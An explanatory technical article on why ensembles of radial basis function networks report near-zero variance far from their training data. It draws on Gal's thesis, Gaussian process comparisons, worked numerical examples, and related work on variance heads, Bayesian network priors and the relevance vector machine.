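# Why ensembles of deterministic networks can report zero variance far from the training data

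## Ensembles, radial basis function networks and Gaussian processes

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained separately on the same task. The average of several neural networks usually predicts better than one network. The spread of their outputs also gives a measure of uncertainty, so users trust a prediction where the members agree and treat it as doubtful where they disagree.

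The models in an ensemble can give the same output for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, in the chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*, gives an extreme case in which every model outputs zero far from its data, so the measured uncertainty is also zero. The argument relies on the formula for an ensemble's variance, radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions, and the Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides its own variance.

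### Where the members' differences come from

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known answers in the training set, and then leaves them fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Statisticians call this a point estimate, meaning one set of weights and one answer per input, with no margin of error. "Deterministic network" means the same thing here, though the term is slightly misleading because the training usually involves chance.

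Training runs differ in their random initial weights and in the random order of the data. Many settings of the weights fit the same training set about equally well, so two runs can produce different functions. To vary the members further, some practitioners use the bootstrap, which draws N examples with replacement from a training set of N. Each member is then trained on a different subset containing about 63% of the distinct examples.

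Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every ensemble member on the full dataset instead of on bootstrap samples. They found that random initialisation and shuffled data gave enough variety, and that resampling made their results worse. The method has barely changed since. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) trains ten copies of a network with different initial weights and random batches.

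A fitted network is uncertain partly because its data are one of many samples that could have been drawn, and partly because training is random. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) pointed out that an ensemble without the bootstrap captures only the randomness of training, because its members all train on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) sets out to measure the two contributions separately by drawing many bootstrap versions of a dataset and training an ensemble on each.

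### The sample variance

Write fₘ(x) for the output of member m at the input x, with M members in all. The ensemble's prediction is the sample mean

f̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x)

and its uncertainty is the sample variance

v(x) = (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))².

Some authors divide by M instead of M − 1, which lowers the result by a fifth for an ensemble of five. Identical outputs, the case that matters most here, give zero either way. Classifiers output a probability for each class, so *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasts of the El Niño cycle, sums the variances of the class probabilities.

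The reason to expect a large v(x) where data are absent is that training fits the members to the same targets only at the training inputs. The members must agree, or nearly agree, at those inputs, but elsewhere their predictions can show any differences that remain from initialisation or resampling. These differences can be larger far from the data than between two neighbouring training points, where a smooth function can vary little.

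This is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate. The formula does not enforce it, because v(x) is computed only from the members' outputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs. If the members are highly correlated, the spread is narrow even when their shared prediction is wrong.

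### How disagreement came to stand for uncertainty

The idea is older than deep learning. Paass, in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm* (1992), was already resampling training sets to estimate how a network's predictions might vary at unseen inputs. Two years later came a short piece of algebra that gave disagreement a precise meaning. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the spread of the members around their mean the "ambiguity". With equal weights it is

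a(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²,

which is the sample variance with divisor M. Let t be the true value at x. Expanding each member's squared error (fₘ(x) − t)² around f̄(x) and averaging, the cross terms cancel, and what remains is

(f̄(x) − t)² = (average squared error of the members) − a(x).

The left side cannot be negative, so the members' average error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore guarantees a large average error, whatever the true value is. But members that agree can still be wrong. If five networks all output 0 where the true value is 3, the ambiguity is 0 and the squared error is 9.

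Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that low ambiguity need not mean low error, and that strongly biased networks implement very similar functions and so agree "even outside the training set". Gal's example in effect illustrates this. Disagreement was still useful for choosing training examples in Krogh and Vedelsby's own test, in which they trained an ensemble of five small networks to learn a square wave. Starting from a single example, they repeatedly added whichever of 800 random inputs produced the largest ambiguity, and the ensemble generalised significantly better than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

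In *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* (1996), Heskes used an ensemble's variance to compute error bars. He trained 25 networks on bootstrap samples of 50 noisy points between −1 and 1. The intervals widened steadily outside that range and also widened near the middle, where he had deliberately placed few points. Heskes concluded that such a method can "never severely overestimate our accuracy" in regions without data.

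One curve is not enough evidence for such a strong claim. The claim also fits poorly with an assumption that Heskes himself named as the method's weak point, which is that the ensemble is unbiased, so its errors scatter around the truth. His networks used tanh units, and their predictions happened to spread apart beyond the data. If the networks all converge on the same wrong value instead, the assumption fails and the intervals shrink where they should grow.

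Two 2016 papers made ensembles a standard tool in deep learning. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) used an ensemble to guide exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Its network for Atari games had ten output branches, or "heads", on top of shared layers, and each head estimated the future reward of every available action. At the start of each game, the algorithm picked one head at random and used it to choose actions until the game ended. The algorithm never compared a variance with a threshold, but disagreement between heads still helped it explore because different heads led to different actions in rarely visited situations. Across 49 games, the method reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than the standard algorithm.

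The variety among heads came from their random initial weights, which, according to Osband and colleagues, act as a prior, an assumption made before any data arrive. They were surprised that this sufficed, and warned that it "will not work in all situations". One explanation they offered was that each head trains toward its own moving target, so small initial differences can grow. Ordinary supervised learning lacks this source of variety because all the members fit the same fixed answers.

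The other paper, by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, recommended five members and brought the method to large image classifiers. For regression, each member outputs a variance as well as a prediction, so it is not quite a point-estimate network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called the plainer method, taking the variance across several networks trained on squared error, a "commonly used heuristic". On a toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, they found it inferior to learning the variance. Gal's argument is aimed at this plainer method.

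### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of unfamiliar input

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise in the data, such as imprecise measurement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which of the many functions that fit the data is right. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove the noise, just as rolling a die more times does not make the next roll easier to predict. The opening chapter of Gal's thesis, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don’t Know*, avoids the common labels "reducible" and "irreducible" because a better measuring instrument can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too.

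Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty look different in an ensemble of classifiers. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the extremes. If every member assigns equal probability to every class, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, but the members differ on which class, the uncertainty is epistemic. This is why the spread between members is usually taken to measure epistemic uncertainty.

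*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) calls ensembles "the field's deployed epistemic estimator" but argues that their spread often measures something other than epistemic uncertainty. When the data don't determine the function, the size of the spread depends on how widely the initial weights were scattered, which is a training setting rather than evidence from the data.

Inputs far from the training data are a specific kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An input is OOD if it is unlike those from the distribution that produced the training data. Gal gives the example of a cat photograph submitted to a website that identifies dog breeds. His other example, a test point well beyond the last measurement on a curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide over time, is both OOD and far from the training data. An input is "far" here if its distance from every training input is large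 compared with the model's length-scale, which is roughly the distance over which the model's output can change appreciably.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between inputs that are unfamiliar and inputs that are far from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reasoned that inputs from a different dataset "would be far away from the training data", and tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters. The letters are out of distribution, but they are images of the same size, with pixel values in the same limited range, and some of them look like digits. The ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. A test with letters is informative about unfamiliar content, but it does not by itself show what happens at a great distance from the training data, which is the subject of Gal's argument.

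### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bumps:

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ exp(−|x − cₖ|² / (2ℓ²)).

Each bump has a centre cₖ, a point in the input space, and |x − cₖ| is the distance from the input x to that centre. The weight wₖ sets the bump's height and may be negative, which makes it a dip. The length-scale ℓ sets the width. A bump contributes its full weight at its centre, 61% of it one length-scale away, and about 1% three length-scales away.

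A simple way to train the network is to fix the centres and the width in advance and choose the weights that best fit the data, which is ordinary linear regression on the bump heights. Training can also move the centres. Either way, the result is a point-estimate network. This version of the formula has no constant term, so the output approaches zero far from all the centres.

### Gaussian processes

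A Gaussian process (GP) describes a probability distribution over functions rather than a single function, and the data then rule out the functions that fit badly. *Regression*, a chapter of the 2006 textbook by Rasmussen and Williams, defines a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables are the function's values at different inputs. A mean, usually taken to be zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′, specify the process.

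The squared-exponential (SE) kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²)).

Values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation decays with distance over the length-scale ℓ. Setting x′ = x gives the prior variance σ², which is how uncertain the output is before any data are observed. Because σ² does not depend on x, the SE kernel assigns the same prior variance to every input, however far it is from the training data.

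Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with observed outputs collected in a vector y, and noise of variance s² in each observation. At a new input x the GP predicts a Gaussian distribution for the function's value, with

mean(x) = **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**.

The bold **k** is a column of n numbers, the kernel values between x and each training input, and **k**ᵀ is the same column written as a row. K is the n × n table of kernel values between the training inputs. I is the identity matrix, so s²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The variance is the prior variance at x minus the reduction due to the observations. It depends on the positions of the training inputs but not on the observed outputs y.

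A single training point shows the behaviour. Take an observed output of 2, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The matrices shrink to ordinary numbers, and the formulas give:

| Distance from the training point | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 length-scale | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

Near the observation, the GP's mean is close to the observed value and its variance is tiny. Three length-scales away, the mean has returned almost to zero and the variance almost to its prior value. The pattern is the same with more data, and Rasmussen and Williams note that the error bars settle at the prior standard deviation away from the data. How quickly they do so depends on the length-scale. When Rasmussen and Williams use a length-scale of 0.3 to fit points generated with a length-scale of 1, the error bars grow rapidly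 away from each point. The same input can therefore be near the data for one model and far from it for another.

The mean has a second reading. The vector α = (K + s²I)⁻¹ y does not depend on the new input, so one can calculate it once and write

mean(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) = Σᵢ (σ²αᵢ) exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / (2ℓ²)).

This is an RBF network with one bump centred on each training input and weights σ²αᵢ. In the example above, it has a single bump of height 1.98. An RBF network with fewer centres, or with weights fitted in some other way, is a sum of the same fading bumps but is generally not the mean of this GP. Even when the match is exact, the network reproduces only the GP's mean, in the middle column of the table, and has no output corresponding to the right column.

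## Why an ensemble of RBF networks reports zero variance far from its data

Gal's objection to ensembles is based on that missing column. It appears in one paragraph of *The Language of Uncertainty*, at the end of a survey of Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. Gal wrote that an ensemble of deterministic networks is not technically a form of Bayesian inference, but that it can still estimate uncertainty and needs less computation than many Bayesian methods. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) cites the page as a criticism of ensembles for having no connection to Bayesian methods, but Gal's complaint on that page is more specifically about what happens to the sample variance.

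He supposes that each member of an ensemble is an RBF network whose output equals the predictive mean of a GP with the SE kernel. Far from the training data, the basis functions have decayed, so every network outputs zero. The sample variance is therefore also zero, and the ensemble predicts zero with very high confidence. A GP with the same mean would also predict zero there, but with a large variance, though it is open to dispute whether a GP with this kernel is a fair standard of comparison.

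The members agree far from the training data because they share a formula in which every term shrinks toward zero with distance. They would agree just as closely if the training outputs had been completely different.

### A proof

Gal gave no proof, but one takes only a few lines. Let d be the distance from the input x to the nearest centre in any of the M members. No bump function at x can then exceed exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)), so the output of each member satisfies

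|fₘ(x)| ≤ (Σₖ |wₖ|) exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)).

Let A be the largest value of Σₖ |wₖ| among the members. The squared deviations of a set of numbers from their own mean never add up to more than their squared deviations from zero, which gives

v(x) ≤ (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ fₘ(x)² ≤ (M/(M − 1)) A² exp(−d² / ℓ²).

The right-hand side goes to zero as d grows, so the sample variance does too. Squaring the outputs removed the 2 from the exponent, so the bound on the variance falls faster than the bound on the outputs.

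The size of A has little effect on how far from the data the outputs fall close to zero. A can be very large, because a network that fits noisy, closely spaced points can end up with huge positive and negative weights that nearly cancel. But the bound puts every output below 0.01 once d exceeds ℓ√(2 ln(A/0.01)), which is 3.0 length-scales for A = 1 and only 4.8 for A = 1000.

The bound uses the distance from the centres, whereas Gal wrote about the distance from the data. The two are the same when the centres are the training inputs, as in the GP mean. If training moves the centres but leaves each within a distance r of some training input, an input at distance D from the data is still at least D − r from every centre. A network with a centre far from the data is an exception, because its output near that centre could be anything. If the bumps have different widths, the bound holds with the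 largest ℓ.

### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with a single bump at 0 and a length-scale of 1. Their weights are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. We can compare this ensemble with a GP that has the same length-scale, a prior variance of 1, and one observation, the value 1 at x = 0, with noise variance 0.025. That noise variance equals the sample variance of the five weights, so the ensemble and the GP have almost the same uncertainty at the observation.

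| x | Standard deviation of the ensemble | Standard deviation of the GP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 1.00 |

At one length-scale from the observation, the ensemble's standard deviation has already fallen by 39%, while the GP's has grown fivefold.

Suppose the true value at x = 3 is 1. The ensemble predicts 0.011, so it is off by about 560 of its own standard deviations. The GP predicts nearly the same value but is off by only about one of its standard deviations, which is an ordinary error. If the true value at x = 4 is also 1, the ensemble is off by about 19,000 standard deviations there.

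If the training outputs have been centered to have mean zero, as is common, zero is a sensible prediction when nothing else is available. The problem is that the ensemble also reports zero variance, as if that prediction were certain. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean doesn't reveal the uncertainty either, because the members' heights differ by the same proportion at every distance. The ratio is 0.158 both at the observation and at x = 3.

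### Changes to the network that alter the result

Many RBF networks add a constant, called an output bias, to the sum of bumps. Far from the data, each member then outputs its own bias, so the sample variance approaches the variance of the biases instead of zero. That variance depends on how training sets the biases. Suppose each bias is the average of the member's training outputs. Members trained on the full dataset then share one bias, so the variance still falls to zero, although their outputs approach that bias instead of zero. Bootstrap members have slightly different averages. If the training outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the biases is about 0.1 with 100 training examples and 0.01 with 10,000. The ensemble's variance at a distant input therefore shrinks as data accumulate, even if none of the new data lie any closer to that input.

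Normalised RBF networks divide by the total height of the bumps:

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x) / Σₖ φₖ(x), where φₖ(x) = exp(−|x − cₖ|² / (2ℓ²)).

All the bumps fade with distance, but the nearest one fades last. With centres at 0 and 1 and a length-scale of 1, the bump at 1 is about 90 times as tall as the bump at 0 when x = 5, so the average gives its weight 99% of the weighting. Each member's output therefore approaches the nearest centre's weight, and the sample variance approaches the variance of that weight across the members. The worked example has only one centre, so the bump cancels from the fraction and each member outputs its weight everywhere. The standard deviation is 0.158 at both x = 0 and x = 300. This is better than zero, but however far an input is from the data, the ensemble gives it the same uncertainty as an input at the edge of the data.

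Gal's example also needs a reason for the members to differ, and taken literally it may not give one. A GP with a given kernel, noise variance and dataset has only one mean function. In training terms, there is only one way to set the heights of fixed bumps that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The random initial weights only set where the search starts, so every run trained to convergence reaches the same solution. An ensemble of such networks has zero variance everywhere, including in the gaps between training points, so distance from the data is not the cause.

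Distance is the cause of the zero variance only if the members disagree near the data and stop disagreeing further out. The bootstrap, which Gal mentions, would produce that pattern, as would centres that move during training or length-scales that differ between members. Different initial weights can also make the members disagree if there are more bumps than training examples and no penalty, because many settings then fit the data perfectly. In every case the variance still goes to zero far from the data, because the bound holds however the members came to differ.

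### Probabilistic members

Gal's remedy was to build the ensemble from probabilistic models, such as GPs, each of which gives a predictive variance σₘ²(x) as well as a mean μₘ(x). One would then draw an output from each member's predictive distribution and compute the sample variance of the draws.

The law of total variance explains why this should help. Pick a member at random and draw an output from it. The expected square of that output is the average of σₘ² + μₘ² over the members. Subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ and rearranging gives

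total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))².

An ensemble's total variance is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. Deterministic members have no variance of their own, so only the variance of the means remains. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine their networks with this formula, and *Uncertainty Quality*, the fourth chapter of Gal's thesis, uses a version of it for a single randomised network run many times.

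Suppose the five networks in the example are replaced with five GPs that use the kernel and noise variance above and have observed 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 respectively at x = 0. At x = 0, the average member variance is 0.024 and the variance of the means is 0.019. At x = 3, the variance of the means falls to about 0.000002, as Gal described, but the average member variance is 0.9999, so the total variance is still close to 1.

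So the remedy works here, but it seems to make the ensemble unnecessary. A single GP would report the same variance at x = 3, because all the uncertainty at that distance comes from the prior variance inside each member. Near the data, the total may be too large. The spread of the five means and the GP's own variance both reflect noise in the one observation, so adding them seems to count the same uncertainty twice.

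Drawing one output per member also gives only a crude estimate of the total variance. The estimate is right on average (with the divisor M − 1), but with five members whose means agree, the standard deviation of the draws is less than half its true value about 9% of the time. Anyone who has the members' means and variances can calculate the total variance directly from the formula.

Section 4.5 of Gal's thesis doesn't test "these ideas", although he wrote earlier in the thesis that he assessed them there. The section is about language models trained with a variant of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Gal trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about 890,000 words. He scored them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. His larger network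 reached 73.4 on the test text, against 78.4 for the earlier network whose set-up he had copied. That is a good result for dropout, but he scored one network at a time on ordinary test text and reported no variance.

An earlier paper on the same experiments, *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), does include an ensemble. Averaging ten of the dropout networks lowered the perplexity from 69.5 to 68.7, a score that had previously taken 38 networks. Each of the ten was probabilistic in Gal's sense, because it predicted by averaging many passes with different units switched off. But perplexity again measures the quality of the prediction, and Gal and Ghahramani left the networks' uncertainty to future research.

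The closest thing to a test comes earlier in *Uncertainty Quality*, where Gal extrapolated the curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide from about 200 measurements. At a point far beyond the data, an ordinary dropout network with five hidden layers predicted 0 with no indication of uncertainty. A GP with the SE kernel gave an equally unreasonable prediction but with wide error bars, as did the same dropout network when Gal kept dropout active at prediction time and measured the spread over repeated passes. These results support the claim that a probabilistic model can indicate uncertainty where a deterministic one does not. However, Gal tested one model at a time, so the results provide little evidence about what an ensemble would add.

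### Why a learned variance need not help

Each regression network in a deep ensemble has its own variance output, or variance head. Whether this head serves as Gal's remedy depends on what it outputs far from the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train both outputs together by treating each observed y as a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The loss for one training example, apart from a constant, is

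½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

Reducing the variance lowers the logarithm term but increases the penalty for a given error. With μ held fixed, the loss is lowest when σ²(x) equals the squared error (y − μ(x))². A smooth function can't match every individual error, so the variance head fits the typical squared error among nearby examples, which is the aleatoric uncertainty if the mean fits well.

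The loss is a sum over training examples, so it doesn't depend on a network's outputs at other inputs. Two networks with the same outputs at every training input have the same loss, even if one gives a variance of 0.001 at some distant point and the other gives 1,000. The output at that point depends on how the network extrapolates.

The variance that an RBF variance head predicts far from the data can be arbitrary. A variance must be positive, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the raw output z through the function log(1 + exp(z)) and add a minimum of about 10⁻⁶. If z is a sum of bumps without a bias, it goes to zero far from the data and the variance goes to log 2, about 0.69. With exp(z), the variance would go to 1, and with z² it would go to 0. These values depend on the choice of function and not on the data, so they would be the same whether y was in metres or kilometres.

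Even if the variance head learned the noise perfectly and extrapolated it correctly, the ensemble in the worked example would still be overconfident at x = 3. Each member would predict a variance of 0.025 everywhere, so the ensemble's standard deviation there would be 0.158 instead of 0.0018. Its prediction would still be about six standard deviations from the true value of 1, because the noise variance does not include uncertainty about the function where there is no data.

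Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the variance head to capture noise and the differences between members to capture "model uncertainty". On their noisy cubic curve, combining five networks improved on a single network with a learned variance, especially further from the training points, as one would hope when the networks' means spread apart. In an ensemble of RBF networks, the means instead converge far from the data, so the ensemble's variance there depends on whatever the variance heads happen to output.

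Most of the measured benefit of variance heads comes from ordinary test data, where the spread between networks is too narrow for a different reason. On a dataset of songs labelled by year of release, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took five networks trained on squared error and built 80% prediction intervals from the spread of their outputs. Only 20% of the test observations fell inside those intervals. The test songs came from the same collection as the training songs, so this is not the kind of variance collapse Gal described. Networks can correctly agree on the typical year for a certain sound while individual songs scatter widely around it. A variance head adds an estimate of that scatter, which the spread between networks omits.

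The same omission probably explains much of the gap in their results on Boston house prices. The average loss on test data, computed with a formula like the one above, was 17.3 for the five squared-error networks and 10.6 for ten such networks. One network with a variance head had a loss of 2.6, although its predictions were no more accurate.

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, examined how a variance head behaves outside the data. They fitted a network to a wavy curve on the interval from 0 to 10, with noise that grew along it. The mean followed the curve almost perfectly within the interval but went wrong beyond it. The variance was too small within the interval and did not increase outside it. They then compared six methods, including a GP and a deep ensemble, on 500 such points. They checked whether the variance followed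 the changing noise, was large enough within the data, and was high outside it. Only their own method met all three criteria, but this result alone doesn't show which ones the deep ensemble failed.

Their method puts distance into the formula by hand. It keeps a set of points that represent the training data and measures the distance δ from a new input to the nearest of them. The reported variance is

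(1 − ν(δ)) σ̂²(x) + ν(δ) η,

where σ̂²(x) is the learned variance, ν rises from about 0 to 1 as δ grows, and η is a value fixed in advance. Far away the result is η whatever the network outputs. Detlefsen and colleagues modelled this on the GP, and η does the work of the prior variance. When they tested the parts of their method separately on four standard datasets, changes to how the network learns the variance improved the test scores more than this one did. That isn't surprising, since a test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains few distant inputs and so gives little credit for handling them well.

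Another approach is to train the variance in the empty regions too, using artificial inputs. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, generate these inputs by starting from the training distribution and moving step by step towards places where data are scarcer. They train the mean first, so that the artificial inputs can't spoil its predictions, and then train the variance at those inputs towards a chosen prior. In a simple regression test without the artificial inputs, the variance levelled off outside the data at an arbitrary constant. Artificial inputs close to the training data were enough to bring it to the intended level further out. Segonne and colleagues had set that level to the highest noise variance in the data, so they still chose the value far away, as Detlefsen and colleagues did with η.

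## Whether exact Bayesian inference avoids the problem

Gal's comparison suggests that a properly Bayesian model would have reported the uncertainty that the ensemble missed. Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018) disputed this in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, arguing that Gal had compared the ensemble with the wrong GP. The GP that corresponds to a Bayesian RBF network has the SE kernel only if the network's prior has infinite variance. With a finite variance, they wrote, the GP also "outputs zero with high confidence far from the data".

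A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights. Conditioning on the data turns the prior into the posterior, and the spread of the outputs under the posterior is the network's uncertainty. Exact inference means computing the posterior without approximation. This is infeasible for most networks, but a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, and the posterior mean and variance of its outputs then have exact formulas.

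Exact inference may not help, because observations can only reduce a GP's prior variance k(x, x). Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), similarly proved that adding training points never widens the error bars of a model that is linear in its weights. They also noted that an input keeps its prior variance if its prior covariance with every training point is zero. So an exact Bayesian model is uncertain far from the data only if its prior was uncertain there.

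### The prior variance of a wide RBF network

Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), worked out the kernel on which Pearce and colleagues relied. Take an RBF network with one input and H bumps of width g:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ exp(−(x − cⱼ)² / (2g²)).

Under the prior, each height vⱼ has mean zero and variance ω²/H, and each centre cⱼ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance u². Dividing by H keeps the total variance fixed as the network grows.

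To find the prior variance at x, square f(x) and average over the prior. The heights are independent with mean zero, so the products of different bumps average to nothing. What remains is ω² times the average of exp(−(x − c)² / g²) over the possible centres c, and that integral has a closed form:

k(x, x) = ω² · g/√(2u² + g²) · exp(−x² / (2u² + g²)).

The exponential makes the prior variance fall with distance from the origin, because the prior places most of the centres near the origin and few bumps lie further out. With g = u = 1, the prior variance is 5% of its value at the origin when x = 3, and 0.02% when x = 5. Raising u to 10 keeps it at 88% when x = 5, but it still falls to about 1% when x = 30.

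The same calculation for two different inputs gives the full kernel:

k(x, x′) = ω² · g/√(2u² + g²) · exp(−x² / (2m²)) · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2r²)) · exp(−x′² / (2m²)),

where m² = 2u² + g² and r² = 2g² + g⁴/u². The middle exponential is an SE kernel with length-scale r. The exponentials on either side of it shrink the outputs towards zero away from the origin, and Williams describes m as the radius within which the function differs significantly from zero.

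As u grows, those outer factors approach 1 and r approaches √2 g, which leaves the SE kernel. But spreading the same bumps over a wider area thins them out, so the factor g/√(2u² + g²) goes to zero and ω² must grow without limit to compensate. Williams noted in a footnote that the central limit theorem, which makes the infinite network a GP, then no longer applies. Networks of this kind can therefore approach the SE kernel but not reach it.

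The table below shows how this affects the posterior after a single observation at x = 0 with noise variance 0.025. The bumps have width 1, and ω² is chosen so that the prior variance at the origin is 1.

| x | Posterior standard deviation, u = 1 | u = 10 | u → ∞ (SE kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
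| 30 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ | 0.11 | 1.00 |

With u = 1, the uncertainty rises as x moves away from the observation, peaks at about 0.5 near x = 1.5, and then falls toward zero. If the observed value and the true value at x = 5 are both 1, the exact posterior at x = 5 is off by more than 60 of its own standard deviations. With u = 10, it is off by about one standard deviation. So the reply by Pearce and colleagues is correct for any finite u, but how much it matters depends on how far out the inputs lie. For inputs up to x = 5, there is little difference between u = 10 and the SE kernel.

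A real network has a finite number of bumps, so a larger u spreads them more thinly. Williams expected a larger radius m to require more hidden units for the same quality of approximation. To keep the bumps equally dense around the origin, a tenfold increase in u requires ten times as many units with one input, but ten billion times as many with ten inputs.

The collapse also depends on distance from the origin rather than from the data. If all the training inputs were near x = 20 and u were 1, the prior variance would be almost zero at the training points, and the model could barely fit them. Most people centre the inputs before training, which puts the origin in the middle of the data and makes the two distances roughly the same.

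If the network has an output bias with its own prior variance, that variance adds to k(x, x) at every input, so the prior variance no longer goes to zero. But the bias is a single number that affects every training output, so the data reduce the uncertainty about it. With a bias variance of 1 and the single observation above, the standard deviation far away is 0.71. It shrinks further as observations accumulate, as it does in a bootstrap ensemble with output biases.

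### How an ensemble compares with the exact answer

Pearce and colleagues illustrated their point with a grid of plots for a toy regression problem with one input. Each row used a different kind of hidden unit in a single-layer network of 100 units: ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and rise in a straight line for positive ones), S-shaped units, or RBF units. Each column used a different inference method.

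Pearce and colleagues compared three approximate methods with two references. The references were the exact Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws many settings of the weights from the posterior and is accurate if it runs for long enough. The approximate methods were variational inference, which fits a simple Gaussian distribution to the weights; dropout kept active at prediction time; and an ensemble of ten networks in which each member's weights are pulled towards its own random draw from the prior.

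In the RBF row, every method, including both references, predicted zero with high confidence far from the data. Pearce and colleagues judged their ensemble to be a good but slightly wavy approximation to the references, and found that it tended to overestimate the variance. It captured the uncertainty in the gaps between training points much better than variational inference or dropout did.

The plots support the claim about the GP, which already follows from the kernel. They are weaker evidence of how good the ensemble is far from the data, because the bumps fade there and both a poor method and an exact one will give almost zero variance. In that row, the methods can be distinguished only in the gaps and just outside the data. Pearce and colleagues also gave no measure of the match, and a toy problem with one input makes it easy to spread the centres widely enough.

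### The same fault in the relevance vector machine

Researchers had seen the same behaviour years before Gal's thesis in a model unrelated to ensembles. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) introduced a Bayesian method that predicts with a weighted sum of basis functions, usually one bump centred on each training input. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and its own variance τₖ². Training adjusts these variances to make the observed data as probable as possible, and most of them shrink to zero, which removes the corresponding bumps. The inputs whose bumps remain are called "relevance vectors", and the model is fast because there are few of them.

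Once the variances τₖ² are fixed, the inference is exact, and the relevance vector machine is a GP with the kernel

k(x, x′) = Σₖ τₖ² φₖ(x) φₖ(x′),

where φₖ is the k-th basis function. Far from every relevance vector all the φₖ are close to zero, so k(x, x) is too. The predictive variance for a new observation falls to the variance of the noise, and the model reports no uncertainty about the function at all.

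In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (2005), Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela credited Tipping with noticing that the relevance vector machine's prior has no signal far from the training points. They found this prior odd, because it makes the function flat wherever there happen to be no data. In their illustration, uncertainty about the function is greatest around the relevance vectors and disappears with distance, the reverse of what a user would want. Bishop warned in his 2006 textbook that any Bayesian regression on localised basis functions "becomes very confident in its predictions" outside the region that the basis functions cover. He added that a GP avoids the problem, which is true of the SE kernel but not of the kernel Williams had derived ten years earlier.

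Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela traced the problem to Gaussian processes they called degenerate, whose kernels are sums of finitely many terms. With M basis functions, the model can only produce combinations of those M functions. They suggested picturing function values drawn from the prior one at a time, each consistent with those before it. The first M values can vary considerably, but they fix the weights, so every later value is essentially determined.

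Degeneracy and fading bumps are separate faults, although the relevance vector machine has both. The kernel cos(x − x′) is degenerate because every function it allows has the form a cos x + b sin x. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere, but exact observations at x = 0 and x = π/2 determine a and b, so the posterior variance is then zero even at x = 1000. Williams's kernel with a finite u comes from infinitely many bumps and isn't degenerate, but its variance still vanishes with distance.

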